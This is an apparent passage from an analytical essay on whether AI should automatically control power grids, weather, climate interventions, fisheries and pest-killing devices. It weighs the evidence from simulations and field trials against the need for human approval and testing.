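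NERC also has rules for automatic schemes that detect a dangerous condition and respond by disconnecting generators or customers or switching lines. Its standard PRC-012-2 requires companies to submit each scheme for review before using it, and planners to reassess it at least every five years. The planners must check that it does not interfere with other automatic systems. For all but the least important schemes, they must also show that the grid would stay stable, without a cascade of failures, if one faulty component triggered the scheme by mistake.

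This last requirement would also be a useful test for an AI controller. For a conventional scheme, engineers can list the few actions a fault could trigger and simulate each one. An AI with access to every substation could take far too many actions to check this way. If it could operate only three switches, engineers could simulate all eight combinations of their positions under many conditions.

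American organizations have mostly kept to the lower levels of autonomy. ERCOT has recommendation tools, for example, and Idaho National Laboratory has called for manual modes. A manual mode is of little use in an emergency that lasts 24 seconds, so the short time to react remains the main difficulty.

### What faster control could have done in Spain

The Spanish and Portuguese blackout of 28 April 2025 was an emergency of that kind. Its decisive phase lasted 24 seconds, less than a tenth of one time step in the L2RPN competition. The competition's rules also disconnect lines that carry too much current, whereas in Spain generators disconnected in a cascade because the voltage was too high. A controller that performed well in the competition would have been too slow to help and untrained for this kind of failure.

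Operators control voltage mainly through *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. ENTSO-E's expert panel notes that Spain's limit was close to the voltage at which generators disconnected to protect themselves.

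The first group, in Granada, was producing 355 MW when it disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. Generators that had been absorbing reactive power stopped when they disconnected, so the voltage rose further and caused more generators to disconnect.

A machine would have had ample time in the 19-second gap to connect the shunt reactors (which absorb reactive power) that operators had no time to connect by hand. It would have needed only a rule to connect a reactor whenever the voltage stayed too high for a second or two. The panel does not say that this alone would have prevented the blackout.

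Spain's wind and solar farms could also have responded to the high voltage, but many kept a fixed ratio between the power they produced and the reactive power they absorbed. For example, a solar farm might absorb 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW it produces. If its output falls from 500 MW to 300 MW, it absorbs 60 units instead of 100, which raises the voltage even if it is already too high. A farm that responded to voltage would absorb more reactive power when the voltage was too high.

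Spain is now making that change with conventional controls. By October 2026 the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had authorized 15 GW of renewable capacity to help control voltage, out of 32.5 GW that could do so, according to *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* ("Red Eléctrica Enables 15 GW of Renewables to Boost Voltage Control") (Acosta, 2026). About 5 GW of the 15 GW had joined in the previous three months.

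But automatic action also contributed to what went wrong. Generators disconnected because of their own protection settings, many of which did not meet the official requirements or the needs of the grid. This protected each plant but endangered the grid. Some plants had also been changing their output so abruptly that, according to ENTSO-E, the effect on voltage was sometimes comparable to switching equipment on or off. Controlling each plant faster, without coordination, could have made both problems worse.

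The automatic disconnection of customers, which responds to falling frequency rather than to voltage, may also have done harm. Disconnecting customers removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and leaves the lines more lightly loaded, and both effects tend to raise the voltage. A faster version of the scheme might therefore have sped up the collapse.

Even automatic reactors could have switched at the wrong time. Earlier that day the voltage had swung up and down, and operators had disconnected reactors when it was low. A controller that reacted instantly to each dip might have disconnected more of them shortly before the voltage rose. Many such controllers acting at once could also overcorrect, and this risk grows with the number of separate AI agents on a grid.

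French and Spanish operators calmed those swings by following an agreed procedure that also raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range at that point. An AI would have had to take both effects into account, and one rewarded only for calming the swings would have learned to raise the voltage too. It would also have had little relevant experience, because this was the first blackout of its kind in Europe. Digital Substation reports that even afterwards investigators could not fully reconstruct the swings, because the grid had too few fast sensors.

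The most useful decision may have come much earlier. Aelec, the association of Spain's large electricity companies, blames Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from conventional plants whose rotors turn in step with the grid and which can help hold the voltage steady. It also says the operator ignored repeated warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) ("Big Utilities Insist on Blaming REE for the Blackout"). Aelec has an interest in that account, because its members own conventional plants and the expert panel found that such plants' voltage support had been ineffective. But if Aelec is even partly right, an AI could have helped by recommending a different set of power stations the day before, when operators still had hours to check its advice.

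## Steering the weather or the climate by automatic control

AI can forecast the weather very well, but forecasting doesn't provide a way to change it. A grid operator can open a switch and see the effect on the lines within seconds. A controller for the atmosphere would need equipment powerful enough to alter the atmosphere and a way to tell which changes the equipment had caused. Cloud seeding is the only method in regular use today. Research on steering storms and cooling the planet has been done almost entirely in computer models.

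### Cloud seeding

Some clouds contain water that is below freezing but still liquid. Silver iodide particles, released from aircraft, drones or the ground, give that water something to freeze onto, and the crystals grow until they fall. Seeding therefore works only if a suitable cloud already exists.

The best measurement of how much water cloud seeding produces comes from SNOWIE, a 2017 experiment in Idaho. According to National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West's Water Crisis?* (2026), one 24-minute seeding run produced over 89 million gallons of water, enough to fill 135 Olympic swimming pools. Katja Friedrich, one of the scientists, said this was less than they had hoped for. Rainmaker, an American company that seeds clouds from drones, says it produced 143 million gallons in operations early in 2026, but Friedrich is sceptical of its figures.

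Measuring what seeding adds over a whole winter is much harder. *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reports estimates of the extra rain or snow ranging from 0 to 20%. Some studies could not distinguish the effect from zero. The electricity company Idaho Power estimates an average gain of about 10%. If a winter's snowfall naturally varies by 25% (one standard deviation), researchers would need to compare about 50 seeded winters with 50 unseeded ones to show that a 10% gain was probably not luck. SNOWIE avoided this problem because radar showed snow forming in lines that matched the aircraft's path.

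An AI could help choose which clouds to seed and when. Letting it launch seeding drones by itself inside a permitted area would not be very dangerous, since most errors would only waste a flight. But it would have trouble learning from its own results, because most of the snow it recorded would have fallen without seeding.

### Small pushes in a chaotic model

Chaos makes the weather hard to predict, but it might also allow small, well-placed pushes to steer it, because a tiny disturbance can grow into a different storm. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested this idea on Lorenz's three-equation model. The fluid in that model turns in one direction and reverses at irregular intervals, and the controller's task was to prevent the reversals.

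One run of the model played the part of nature. The controller could not see that run directly and received only measurements with random errors. It worked as follows:

1. Every eight time steps, it combined the latest measurements with its previous forecasts to estimate the current state.
2. It ran three forecasts, each about 300 steps long, from slightly different starting points.
3. If any of them showed a switch, it compared that forecast with one that showed no switch. The difference between the two determined the direction of the pushes.
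4. It applied a push at each of the next seven steps, then took new measurements and started again.

Each trial lasted 8,000 steps, during which the fluid would normally have switched dozens of times. With pushes of size 0.05, less than 4% of the typical measurement error, the controller prevented every switch in 39 of 40 trials. Weaker pushes of 0.02 succeeded in only 2 trials, and stronger pushes of 0.5 in only 21. Random pushes did not work, and neither did the method when the forecasts were too short to predict the switch.

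The pushes were small compared with the measurement errors, but each was about 9% of the distance that the system moved in one step. A comparable push to a real storm could take an enormous amount of energy. The controller also forecast with the exact equations that governed the simulated system, whereas every real weather model contains errors.

A later controller, described in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024), needed smaller pushes than Miyoshi and Sun's on the same model when both forecast equally far ahead. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (2023), Sun, Miyoshi and Richard prevented extreme events in a larger toy model, even though their controller could measure only part of it.

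These experiments are informative because the controller doesn't know in advance how the weather will develop. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) criticizes earlier studies of storm modification for treating one simulation as the truth and comparing it with a modified copy, over periods longer than anyone can forecast. Researchers in such a study can find a small push that works only because they already know what would have happened without it.

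### Japan's weather-control programme

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funds the Moonshot Goal 8 programme, which aims to protect society from extreme wind and rain by 2050. One of its projects tries to make rain fall at sea so that less falls on land. The latest progress report, JST's *Artificial generation of upstream maritime heavy rains* (2026), describes a simulation of the heavy rain that hit Kyushu, in southern Japan, in August 2021. In the simulation, a controller repeatedly forecast the effects of imaginary offshore structures that slow the wind, and adjusted its plan. This reduced total simulated rainfall in the target area by about 20%.

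In another part of the project, placing such structures at carefully chosen sites and times reduced the intensity of simulated heavy rain by 5–8%. The researchers estimate that suitable conditions occur about four times a year in Kyushu and neighbouring Yamaguchi, but nobody has built the structures. In a separate Moonshot project, also described by JST, simulated seeding with dry ice cut the highest 24-hour rainfall of a July 2020 storm by 15%.

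Fieldwork has just begun. During the winter of 2025–26 a team made preliminary seeding flights over Toyama Bay, mainly to find practical problems such as how to coordinate aircraft and choose clouds. The project's researchers hope to carry out weather-control experiments around 2030.

In simulations of a 2015 flood, small differences in the intervention changed the outcome in an irregular pattern, which the researchers compare to a fractal. If real storms behave like this, a small error in an intervention could have a large effect on the result. For example, an aircraft that arrived ten minutes late could make the plan useless or even harmful.

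Speed would be a good reason to automate here, because a controller would have to choose and act before the storm arrived. But an intervention that keeps rain off one place may send it to another. In one of the project's experiments, an AI model found an intervention that moved the heavy rain south instead of removing it. If people lived there, an AI free to act would be deciding whom to flood. Officials could at least decide in advance where the AI is allowed to send the water.

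### Aerosol injection as a control problem

Stratospheric aerosol injection would use much slower control. The basic method comes from Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First simulations of designing stratospheric sulfate aerosol geoengineering*. Their simulated aircraft released sulfur dioxide, which forms reflective particles, at four latitudes: 30° and 15° north, and 15° and 30° south. The controller measured three features of the planet's temperature:

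- the global average
- the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres
- the difference between the equator and the poles.

The controller compared each of the three features with its target, adjusted the four injections separately, and met the targets. According to the Earth System Grid, which archives the simulations, the aim was to keep all three features at their 2020 levels until 2099 while greenhouse gas emissions stayed very high.

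The following simplified version has two targets, two injection sites and invented numbers. The controller starts from a planned amount, based on a climate model, and corrects it once a year:

correction = 5 × (this year's error) + 2 × (sum of all errors so far)

Errors are in degrees Celsius and corrections in millions of tonnes of sulfur dioxide. This year's plan is 10 million tonnes, half at each site.

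| | Global average | North compared with south |
|---|---|---|
| Error this year | 0.2°C too warm | 0.1°C too warm |
| Sum of errors so far | 0.5°C | 0.25°C |
| Correction | 5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 | 5 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1 |
| Action | Inject 2 million tonnes more in total | Move 1 million tonnes from south to north |

The total rises to 12 million tonnes, or 6 million at each site. Moving one million from south to north leaves 7 million in the north and 5 million in the south.

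The controller uses the sum of past errors to correct a mistaken plan. If the particles reflect less sunlight than the model predicted, the planet stays too warm, the sum keeps growing, and the injection rises until the error disappears. The controller therefore does not need a very accurate climate model. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) argues for using feedback more widely in climate policy for this reason.

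Feedback corrects only what the controller measures. Kravitz and colleagues used annual average temperatures, so their simulated planet became too cool in summer and too warm in winter. It also had less evaporation and rain than in 2020.

### Reinforcement learning on a simulated planet

A controller with three targets cannot manage temperature and rainfall in every region. De Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, therefore proposed a controller that could adjust many more aspects of the injection and would be trained by reinforcement learning on a fast emulator of the climate model HadCM3. The paper was a research plan and did not show that the method works, since they had not trained a controller or shown that an emulator would respond correctly to new patterns of injection.

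Agrawal and Schroder de Witt (2023) took up the plan in *Utilizing AI emulators*. They ran HadCM3 with artificial injections to produce training data for an emulator, and described a method that alternates between improving the emulator and training the controller on it. Farley, MacMartin and colleagues (2026), in *A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration*, presented a different emulator, an advisory tool that lets people compare many injection scenarios quickly.

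The first reported controller of this kind appeared in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Koll and colleagues, 2025). The study used an older, coarse climate model with a simplified ocean instead of an emulator. CO2 doubled at the start of each run, and the controller set the amount of aerosol in seven latitude bands every month for 30 simulated years. It lost points whenever temperature, or the balance between rain and evaporation, differed from present conditions.

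The program's score improved from −400 to −99 over 34 runs. The best strategy that kept aerosol uniform and constant scored −124. That is a weak baseline, and Quan and colleagues have not yet compared their program with the feedback method that most researchers use. The program also set the amount of aerosol directly. A real operator could only choose how much to inject, and winds would then spread the particles.

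When injection began after the planet had already warmed, the program started with about 50% more aerosol than it needed later, because the extra cooling overcame the heat stored in the ocean. This worked well in the simulation, but it should worry a manager, because real operators would be using the largest dose when they had the least experience.

### What automatic action would add

Officials would have months to check each year's injection plan, so speed is a weak reason to automate it. More frequent updates might not help much. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, warmed the ocean surface in a climate model by 4°C and let a program cool it in five bands of latitude. The program worked backwards through the model's equations to calculate the effect of each band's setting. Chaos makes such calculations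 unreliable after about two weeks, so the program planned eight days ahead, applied the plan and then planned again. It removed 92.3% of the warming over land.

Dubey and colleagues then held each band at its average setting instead of changing it every eight days, and the results were about as good. Spreading the same total cooling evenly across the bands did worse, so the location of the cooling mattered, but its timing made no measurable difference. They scored yearly averages, which may hide benefits in particular seasons. They also changed the ocean's temperature directly, which no aircraft could do. Still, the experiment suggests most of the benefit could come from a fixed plan, which people would have plenty of time to approve.

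An AI would also have no safe way to learn to control the climate. Quan and colleagues' program needed 34 runs of 30 years, or 1,020 simulated years, and each run began with the same planet and the same rise in CO2. Engineers could train a controller in simulation and then switch off its learning, but it would retain any errors it had learned from the simulator. The trial with Trane's cooling equipment solved a similar problem by experimenting on the real system on alternate days, which nobody can do with the climate.

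Natural variation would make mistakes hard to see. In the worked example, suppose the 0.2°C error came entirely from El Niño, a temporary natural warming of the Pacific. The controller would inject 5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 million tonnes too much. If the next year were exactly on target, 0.4 million tonnes of the excess would remain, because the controller would still count the old error. A less sensitive controller would make smaller mistakes of this kind but take longer to correct lasting temperature errors.

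The same arithmetic as for the snowfall shows how long it could take to judge a change. If the global average temperature naturally varies by 0.1°C from year to year, detecting 0.1°C of extra cooling would take about eight years of measurements before the change and eight after. Detecting a 5% fall in a region's rainfall, where the natural variation is 20%, would take 128 years before and 128 after. These figures assume that nothing else is changing and that each year is independent. Comparisons with climate models can shorten the wait, but then the answer depends on the model. A person supervising the AI would therefore have time to intervene but might have no clear reason to, and the AI would have no better evidence.

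### Termination shock

Suddenly stopping the injection would let the hidden warming return quickly, because the greenhouse gases would still be there. Researchers call this *termination shock*. Soldatenko and Yusupov (2017), in *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering*, use a simple energy-balance model that gives a rough idea of the speed. With their values, the share of hidden warming that has returned *t* years after the particles disappear is:

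1 − e^(−*t*/5.7)

If the aerosols had been offsetting 1°C of warming, about 0.58°C would return in five years and 0.83°C in ten. By comparison, the planet has recently been warming by roughly 0.25°C per decade. The model leaves out the deep ocean, which would slow the last part of the rise.

Large-scale aerosol injection reverses a common safety rule, because switching it off is itself dangerous. When Google's cooling AI broke a limit, it could switch to a neutral state and let conventional controls take over. The fallback controller for aerosol injection would have to continue at the last approved rate, and people who wanted to end the programme would have to reduce the injections over decades.

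A short interruption would do little harm, however, because the particles already in the air would keep reflecting sunlight for months. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that countries could prevent termination shock fairly easily by keeping spare aircraft and equipment in several places. If they are right, a broken controller is a manageable problem. A war or political dispute that stopped every country from releasing more particles would be much worse, and a better AI would not prevent it.

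### A fixed algorithm instead of politics

Defenders of automatic control can argue that it would be more consistent than politics. Injection might have to continue for a century, through many changes of government. Politicians might cut it after a cold winter or to save money, then increase it after a heatwave. An algorithm that countries had agreed in advance would respond to the same measurements in the same way every year. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued similarly in 1977 that governments can do better in economic policy by committing to a rule than by choosing what looks best at each moment.

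Consistency is a stronger argument for automatic control than speed, because abrupt changes are a major danger of aerosol injection. But it supports a published rule more than it supports AI. Officials could apply the feedback formula with a calculator, and every country could check their work. A neural network would be much harder to check, and retraining could change its behaviour in ways governments had not agreed to. Even a published rule brings consistency only while governments obey it, and a government that controls the aircraft can stop at any time.

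Choosing the target is a larger problem. Dubey and colleagues tested two that sound almost the same. One was to restore the average temperature over land, and the other was to restore its geographical pattern as well. Both removed a similar share of the warming, but aiming only for the average concentrated the cooling on the equator, which left the tropics too dry. With the pattern target, the rainfall error at the equator was almost ten times smaller, so a government in the tropics would have good reason to care which target the algorithm used.

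Scoring rules also contain choices that are easy to miss. Quan and colleagues averaged conditions around each circle of latitude before measuring the error, so extra rain in Mexico could cancel out a drought in India in the score. They also weighted latitudes by area, so a square kilometre of empty ocean counted as much as one of farmland. These simplifications are reasonable in a first experiment, but they would be political decisions in a real programme.

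Countries might also run rival controllers. Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues (2026) model two actors who do not cooperate, each with its own feedback controller and its own goal, such as an average temperature or a certain amount of monsoon rain. Suppose one country wants the planet at 14.5°C and another wants it at 15°C. Whenever the temperature is between the two, the first country's controller injects more particles and the second's injects fewer. Eventually the second country stops injecting, and it cannot remove the first country's particles. The planet ends up at the temperature chosen by the country that wants it coldest, even though both controllers are working perfectly.

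Governments are far from agreeing on a target. At the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2024, Switzerland proposed a group of experts to study solar geoengineering, but withdrew the proposal when countries could not agree on it.

### International rules

No treaty deals specifically with stratospheric aerosol injection, but several existing rules affect it:

- The Environmental Modification Convention of 1976 forbids its members to use environmental modification as a weapon against one another if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. It does not prevent peaceful uses.
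- In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments not to allow geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. They made an exception for small, controlled studies. The decision is not legally binding, and the United States is not a member.
- A 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, would regulate geoengineering that puts material into the ocean. By 2025 too few countries had accepted it for it to take effect, and it would not cover particles released in the stratosphere.
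- Under customary international law, which binds countries even without a treaty, they must take reasonable care not to cause significant harm to other countries.

The duty to avoid harm is the broadest of these, but it would be hard to enforce. A country that blamed its drought on someone else's injection would face the same 128-year problem as the controller. A government that handed the decision to software would still be responsible for it, but could use the software as an excuse.

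National rules can be weaker still. In the United States, anyone who modifies the weather must notify NOAA but does not need its permission. GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) explains that this requirement covers solar geoengineering and concludes that NOAA needs to oversee the system better. Japan's programme has drafted its own principles for responsible research, and JST's *Call for Comments* says that weather control needs both domestic and international rules. None of the treaties limits how much of the decision a machine may make, so governments that authorized an injection programme would have to set that limit themselves.

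## Letting AI set harvests, control species and restore ecosystems

People constantly intervene in ecosystems by setting fishing quotas, poisoning invasive animals and choosing which land to protect. Few of these decisions are urgent, but machines that kill pests may have only seconds to act as an animal passes, and some already do so with nobody watching.

### A fishing quota as a control problem

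For a controller that sets fishing quotas, the state is the size of the stock, the action is the quota, and the reward is usually the catch. The standard simple model, called logistic growth, is:

next year's stock = X + rX(1 − X/K) − catch

Here *X* is this year's stock, *K* is the size it would reach if nobody fished, and *r* is its growth rate when fish are scarce. A small stock grows slowly because it has few breeding fish, and one close to *K* grows slowly because food and space run short. Growth is fastest at *K*/2, where it equals *rK*/4. Fisheries scientists call this amount the maximum sustainable yield.

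Suppose *K* is 100,000 tonnes and *r* is 0.4. The maximum sustainable yield is then 10,000 tonnes a year, from a stock of 50,000 tonnes. A manager who slightly overestimates the growth rate sets the quota 5% too high, at 10,500 tonnes.

| Year | Stock (tonnes) | Growth that year | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 44,700 | 9,890 | 10,500 |
| 20 | 36,600 | 9,280 | 10,500 |
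| 30 | 11,700 | 4,120 | 10,500 |
| 31 | 5,300 | 2,000 | 10,500 |

In year 31 the quota was larger than the remaining stock. Yet the stock fell by only 11% in the first ten years, a decline that a survey with a typical error of 20% could easily miss.

The stock collapses because the quota stays the same as the stock shrinks. If the manager allowed the fleet to take a fixed share of the stock, the best share would be *r*/2, or 20%. The same 5% mistake would raise this to 21%, and the stock would settle at 47,500 tonnes with a yearly catch of 9,975. Adjusting the catch to the stock therefore makes the mistake nearly harmless, and it doesn't require AI. But the rule depends on accurate surveys. If surveys consistently counted twice as many fish as there were, the fleet would take 40% of the real stock each year and eventually wipe it out.

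### Learned quotas in simulated fisheries

A learned controller can work out such a rule without knowing the growth equation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained one on a simulated fishery. Mathematicians already knew the best policy for this fishery, which is to catch everything above a certain stock size and nothing below it. Over 100 simulations, the controller's total reward was indistinguishable from the optimum. It set quotas slightly too low when the stock was large, probably because it had rarely met large stocks in training.

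Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then gave the program the historical record of Argentine hake, a stock that declined markedly between 1986 and 2014 while catches fell only slowly. The program would have recommended lower catches for most of that time and eventually closed the fishery. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered. The comparison is also weak evidence in favour of AI, since the textbook rule closes a depleted fishery too. Argentina's problem may have been unwillingness to cut catches, which a better calculation would not fix.

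Their other experiment used a problem with no known solution. The pressure on a simulated ecosystem, such as from a warming climate, rose slowly from 0.19, and the ecosystem would collapse suddenly at about 0.215. After a collapse, it would not recover until the pressure had fallen to 0.165, so prevention was much cheaper than repair. Each year the controller chose how much effort to put into reducing the pressure, and doubling the effort quadrupled the cost.

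Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared the program with a rule that exactly cancelled each year's deterioration. That rule left the ecosystem close to collapse, and random variation eventually made it collapse in most simulations. The program spent heavily at first to move the ecosystem further from collapse, and it usually restored the ecosystem if it collapsed anyway. It abandoned the ecosystem as too expensive to restore in only 3 of the 100 simulations.

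The early spending took about 200 simulated years to pay off, and few governments would wait that long. The simple rule was also easy to beat. A person could have improved it by keeping a safety margin, and the experiment does not show how much better the program would have done than that improved rule.

### An approximate answer to a better model

Fisheries managers often use a simple model because they can solve it exactly. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) examines when an approximate solution to a more realistic model is better. It compares a learned controller with two conventional rules, one that sets the catch at a fixed share of the stock and one that stops fishing when the stock falls below a threshold. The researchers tuned both rules in the same simulations they used to train the controller.

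Each simulation lasted 200 years unless a species fell below 5% of the maximum stock, which they counted as near-extinction. The results depended on the ecosystem:

- *One species.* The program rediscovered the threshold rule, and taking a fixed share did considerably worse.
- *Three species, one of them fished.* A predator ate two competing species. All the methods performed about equally well.
- *Three species, two of them fished.* The program did best, and the fixed share beat the threshold rule.
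- *The same, with one species' growth rate halving over 100 years.* This was a crude imitation of climate change. The program kept its lead.

In the third case, the rule that was best for one species became the worst for three, which shows the risk of trusting an exact solution to the wrong model. Most of the early failures happened because the predator starved as its prey disappeared. The program had learned to reduce fishing when predators became scarce. A manager could also avoid most crashes by lowering the fixed share, but would give up around 15% of the reward.

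However, the conventional rules set each species' catch from that species' numbers alone, while the program had data on all three. Part of its advantage may therefore come from having more information. Nobody tested a simple rule such as "halve the catch when predators are scarce", which a fisheries agency could easily explain to fishers.

The program also received perfect counts of every species, and the fleet caught exactly what the program ordered. When Montealegre-Mora and colleagues varied the ecosystem's parameters to check their results, they trained a new program for each version. The check shows that the method works on many simulated ecosystems, but not whether a program trained on one would work on another. A manager needs to know that, because a real fishery will always differ from its simulator.

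In the one-species case, the program also learned to fish heavily at some very low stock sizes, just when a manager would most want it to stop. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suggest that this behavior was left over from early training. When a crash was imminent, the program could earn more by catching the remaining fish first. Crashes later became so rare that it had little chance to unlearn this. As with rare storms, such a fault would barely show up in average scores.

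### Thirty lakes in Alberta

*Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic model of walleye, a fish that anglers catch in about 30 specially licensed lakes in Alberta, Canada. In about one year in 40, the number of young fish that survive is 10 to 30 times the usual number. The simulated managers saw only survey results with a typical error of 10%.

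The study used three goals: the largest total catch, a steady catch from year to year, and the largest catch of trophy fish more than ten years old. The scores below are averages over 500 simulations, and each column has its own scale.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of the stock | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's standard precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
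| The same type of rule, tuned by computer | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned, using stock size | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned, using stock size and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For the first two goals, a computer-tuned version of the ordinary rule did as well as any learned rule. A learned rule did clearly better only for trophy fish, by about 30%, and only when it was given the fish's average weight. Its strategy was to leave the young fish alone for roughly 8 to 15 years after an exceptional year, then catch up to three quarters of the vulnerable fish in a single year. People could copy that strategy once the program had found it, so the benefit does not depend on letting the program set quotas.

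None of these programs has set a quota for a real stock. The Alberta lakes would be a good place to try, because managers could assign rules to different lakes at random. If each of 30 lakes had a one-in-40 chance of an exceptional year each year, one would occur somewhere about every 16 months. But it would take another decade or so to find out whether waiting for the fish to grow had been worthwhile.

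### A trap that decides when to fire

In parts of Australia, a solar-powered device called the Felixer already selects which animals to kill. It sprays poisonous gel onto passing feral cats, which swallow the poison when they groom themselves. Feral cats have contributed to most of Australia's 30 or so mammal extinctions since European settlement, and they often ignore poisoned bait because they prefer live prey.

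*Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) explains how the original Felixer recognizes a cat. It has four laser sensors arranged in a diamond. An animal must cross the two middle beams at the same time and at about the same distance, move at about a cat's speed, and block the bottom beam only as briefly as a walking cat's legs would. An animal that touches the top beam is too tall to be a cat. Newer versions add a camera with AI image recognition.

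The device fires without supervision, since no person approves or watches each shot, although people decide where it stands and how much poison it holds. Requiring a person to approve each shot would be impractical at a remote site, where a cat may pass at any hour of the night.

Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020), in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, placed 20 Felixer traps in a fenced area of South Australia for six weeks. The traps fired 33 times, always at cats, and did not fire at any of the 1,024 other animals, people and vehicles that passed. According to *Felixer, the grooming trap, works to control feral cats* (2020), the traps eliminated about two thirds of the cats in the area.

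*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer trial with less favourable results, in which up to nine devices ran in the Strzelecki Desert over 30 months. The devices fired at only 292 of the 1,144 cats that passed, and technical faults took up a lot of staff time. The devices were correct in 99.93% of 17,425 encounters with animals and moving objects, which implies about a dozen wrong shots, or roughly one in every 25 shots fired. The error rate per shot is more useful than the rate per encounter to someone worried about a rare native species.

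It is sensible for the device to miss most cats if that spares other animals, because a missed cat may walk past again, but nobody can undo a poisoning. This tradeoff depends on which animals live nearby. When Rickards and colleagues tested the laser version in Tasmania without poison, it classified Tasmanian devils as targets in 23.1% of 528 passes. Devils are endangered, and their size and gait resemble a cat's. The device misclassified spotted-tailed quolls only once in 507 passes, although the researchers had expected this native carnivore to be the problem.

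This is distribution shift in a very simple machine, and good results on the mainland did not reveal it. The harm would have been less than the error rate suggests. One shot contains 8 milligrams of poison, and 4.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half of the devils that receive it. A single shot would therefore kill half of the devils weighing 1.9 kilograms, but independent young devils already weigh about 2.5 kilograms. Heavier devils could still fall ill, or die after several shots.

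The Australian rules now require the kind of test that exposed this problem. Feral Cat and Fox's *Feral cat management tool*, a guide for land managers, says a device must first spend at least two weeks taking photographs without poison. Nobody may arm it if it targets more than 0.5% of other animals. Only trained and authorized people may load it, normally with no more than ten doses, and pets can wear Bluetooth tags that switch it off. Dempster's *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* reports that senior managers of public land in that state also need a permit.

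These limits are good, but two weeks may be too short. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.5%, a device would have to let about 600 other animals pass without a mistake. A quiet site might not get that many in months. The device would also need enough passes by each vulnerable species, because correctly ignoring thousands of kangaroos doesn't show that it would ignore devils.

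Independent checks matter all the more because John Read, who took part in all three trials, runs the company that develops the device. The device also uses a "proprietary algorithm" to determine when to fire (Chambers, Wayne and colleagues, 2023, *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control*), so a land manager can test its behaviour but may not be able to inspect the algorithm.

### Robots on the Great Barrier Reef

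The crown-of-thorns starfish eats coral and has caused much of the damage to the Great Barrier Reef. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology built an underwater robot, COTSbot, that finds the starfish and injects them with bile salts. It carries enough for about 200 injections.

The researchers increased the robot's autonomy in stages. At first it was tethered to a boat, and people confirmed every starfish and approved every injection, according to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*. Once it had performed well, they let it act while they monitored it. Science Times (2015) describes an intermediate step, in which the robot would photograph a doubtful target and wait for a person's decision. That saves human attention for difficult cases, but it works only if the robot can detect which identifications are uncertain.

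According to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*, an early detector was only about 65% accurate, partly because some corals are also spiky. Machine learning had raised accuracy to 99% by 2019. A mistaken injection should also do little harm, since the developers say the bile salts have no known effect on the environment. The robot is therefore a better candidate for autonomy than a poison trap.

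Even a perfectly accurate robot could be the wrong remedy. The starfish is native to the reef, and Scientific American reports that its outbreaks may follow overfishing of its predators. A robot that can only inject starfish can't detect whether overfishing is the cause. If it is, limiting fishing might prevent the outbreaks, while robots would have to keep killing starfish indefinitely.

### Choosing reserves and maintaining wild places

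AI can also help choose which areas to protect. Choosing those with the most species can waste money. If area A has ten species, area B has nine of the same ten, and area C has four found nowhere else, protecting A and B saves ten species, while protecting A and C saves fourteen. With thousands of areas, changing threats and a limited budget, the best choice is much harder to find. In 2022 Daniele Silvestro and colleagues presented CAPTAIN, a program trained by reinforcement learning for this task. In their tests it protected more species than simple selection methods and did better than existing planning software.

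CAPTAIN gives advice, and there is little reason to give it more autonomy, since creating a reserve takes years of negotiation with the people who live there.

The landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis made a much bolder proposal. In *Designing Autonomy* (2017), they asked whether a deep-learning system could maintain a wild place without direct human intervention. Conservationists now keep many "wild" places going through constant work, such as replanting and killing invasive species, and each intervention imposes somebody's idea of what the place should look like. An automated system might do this work and let the ecosystem develop in ways that nobody had planned.

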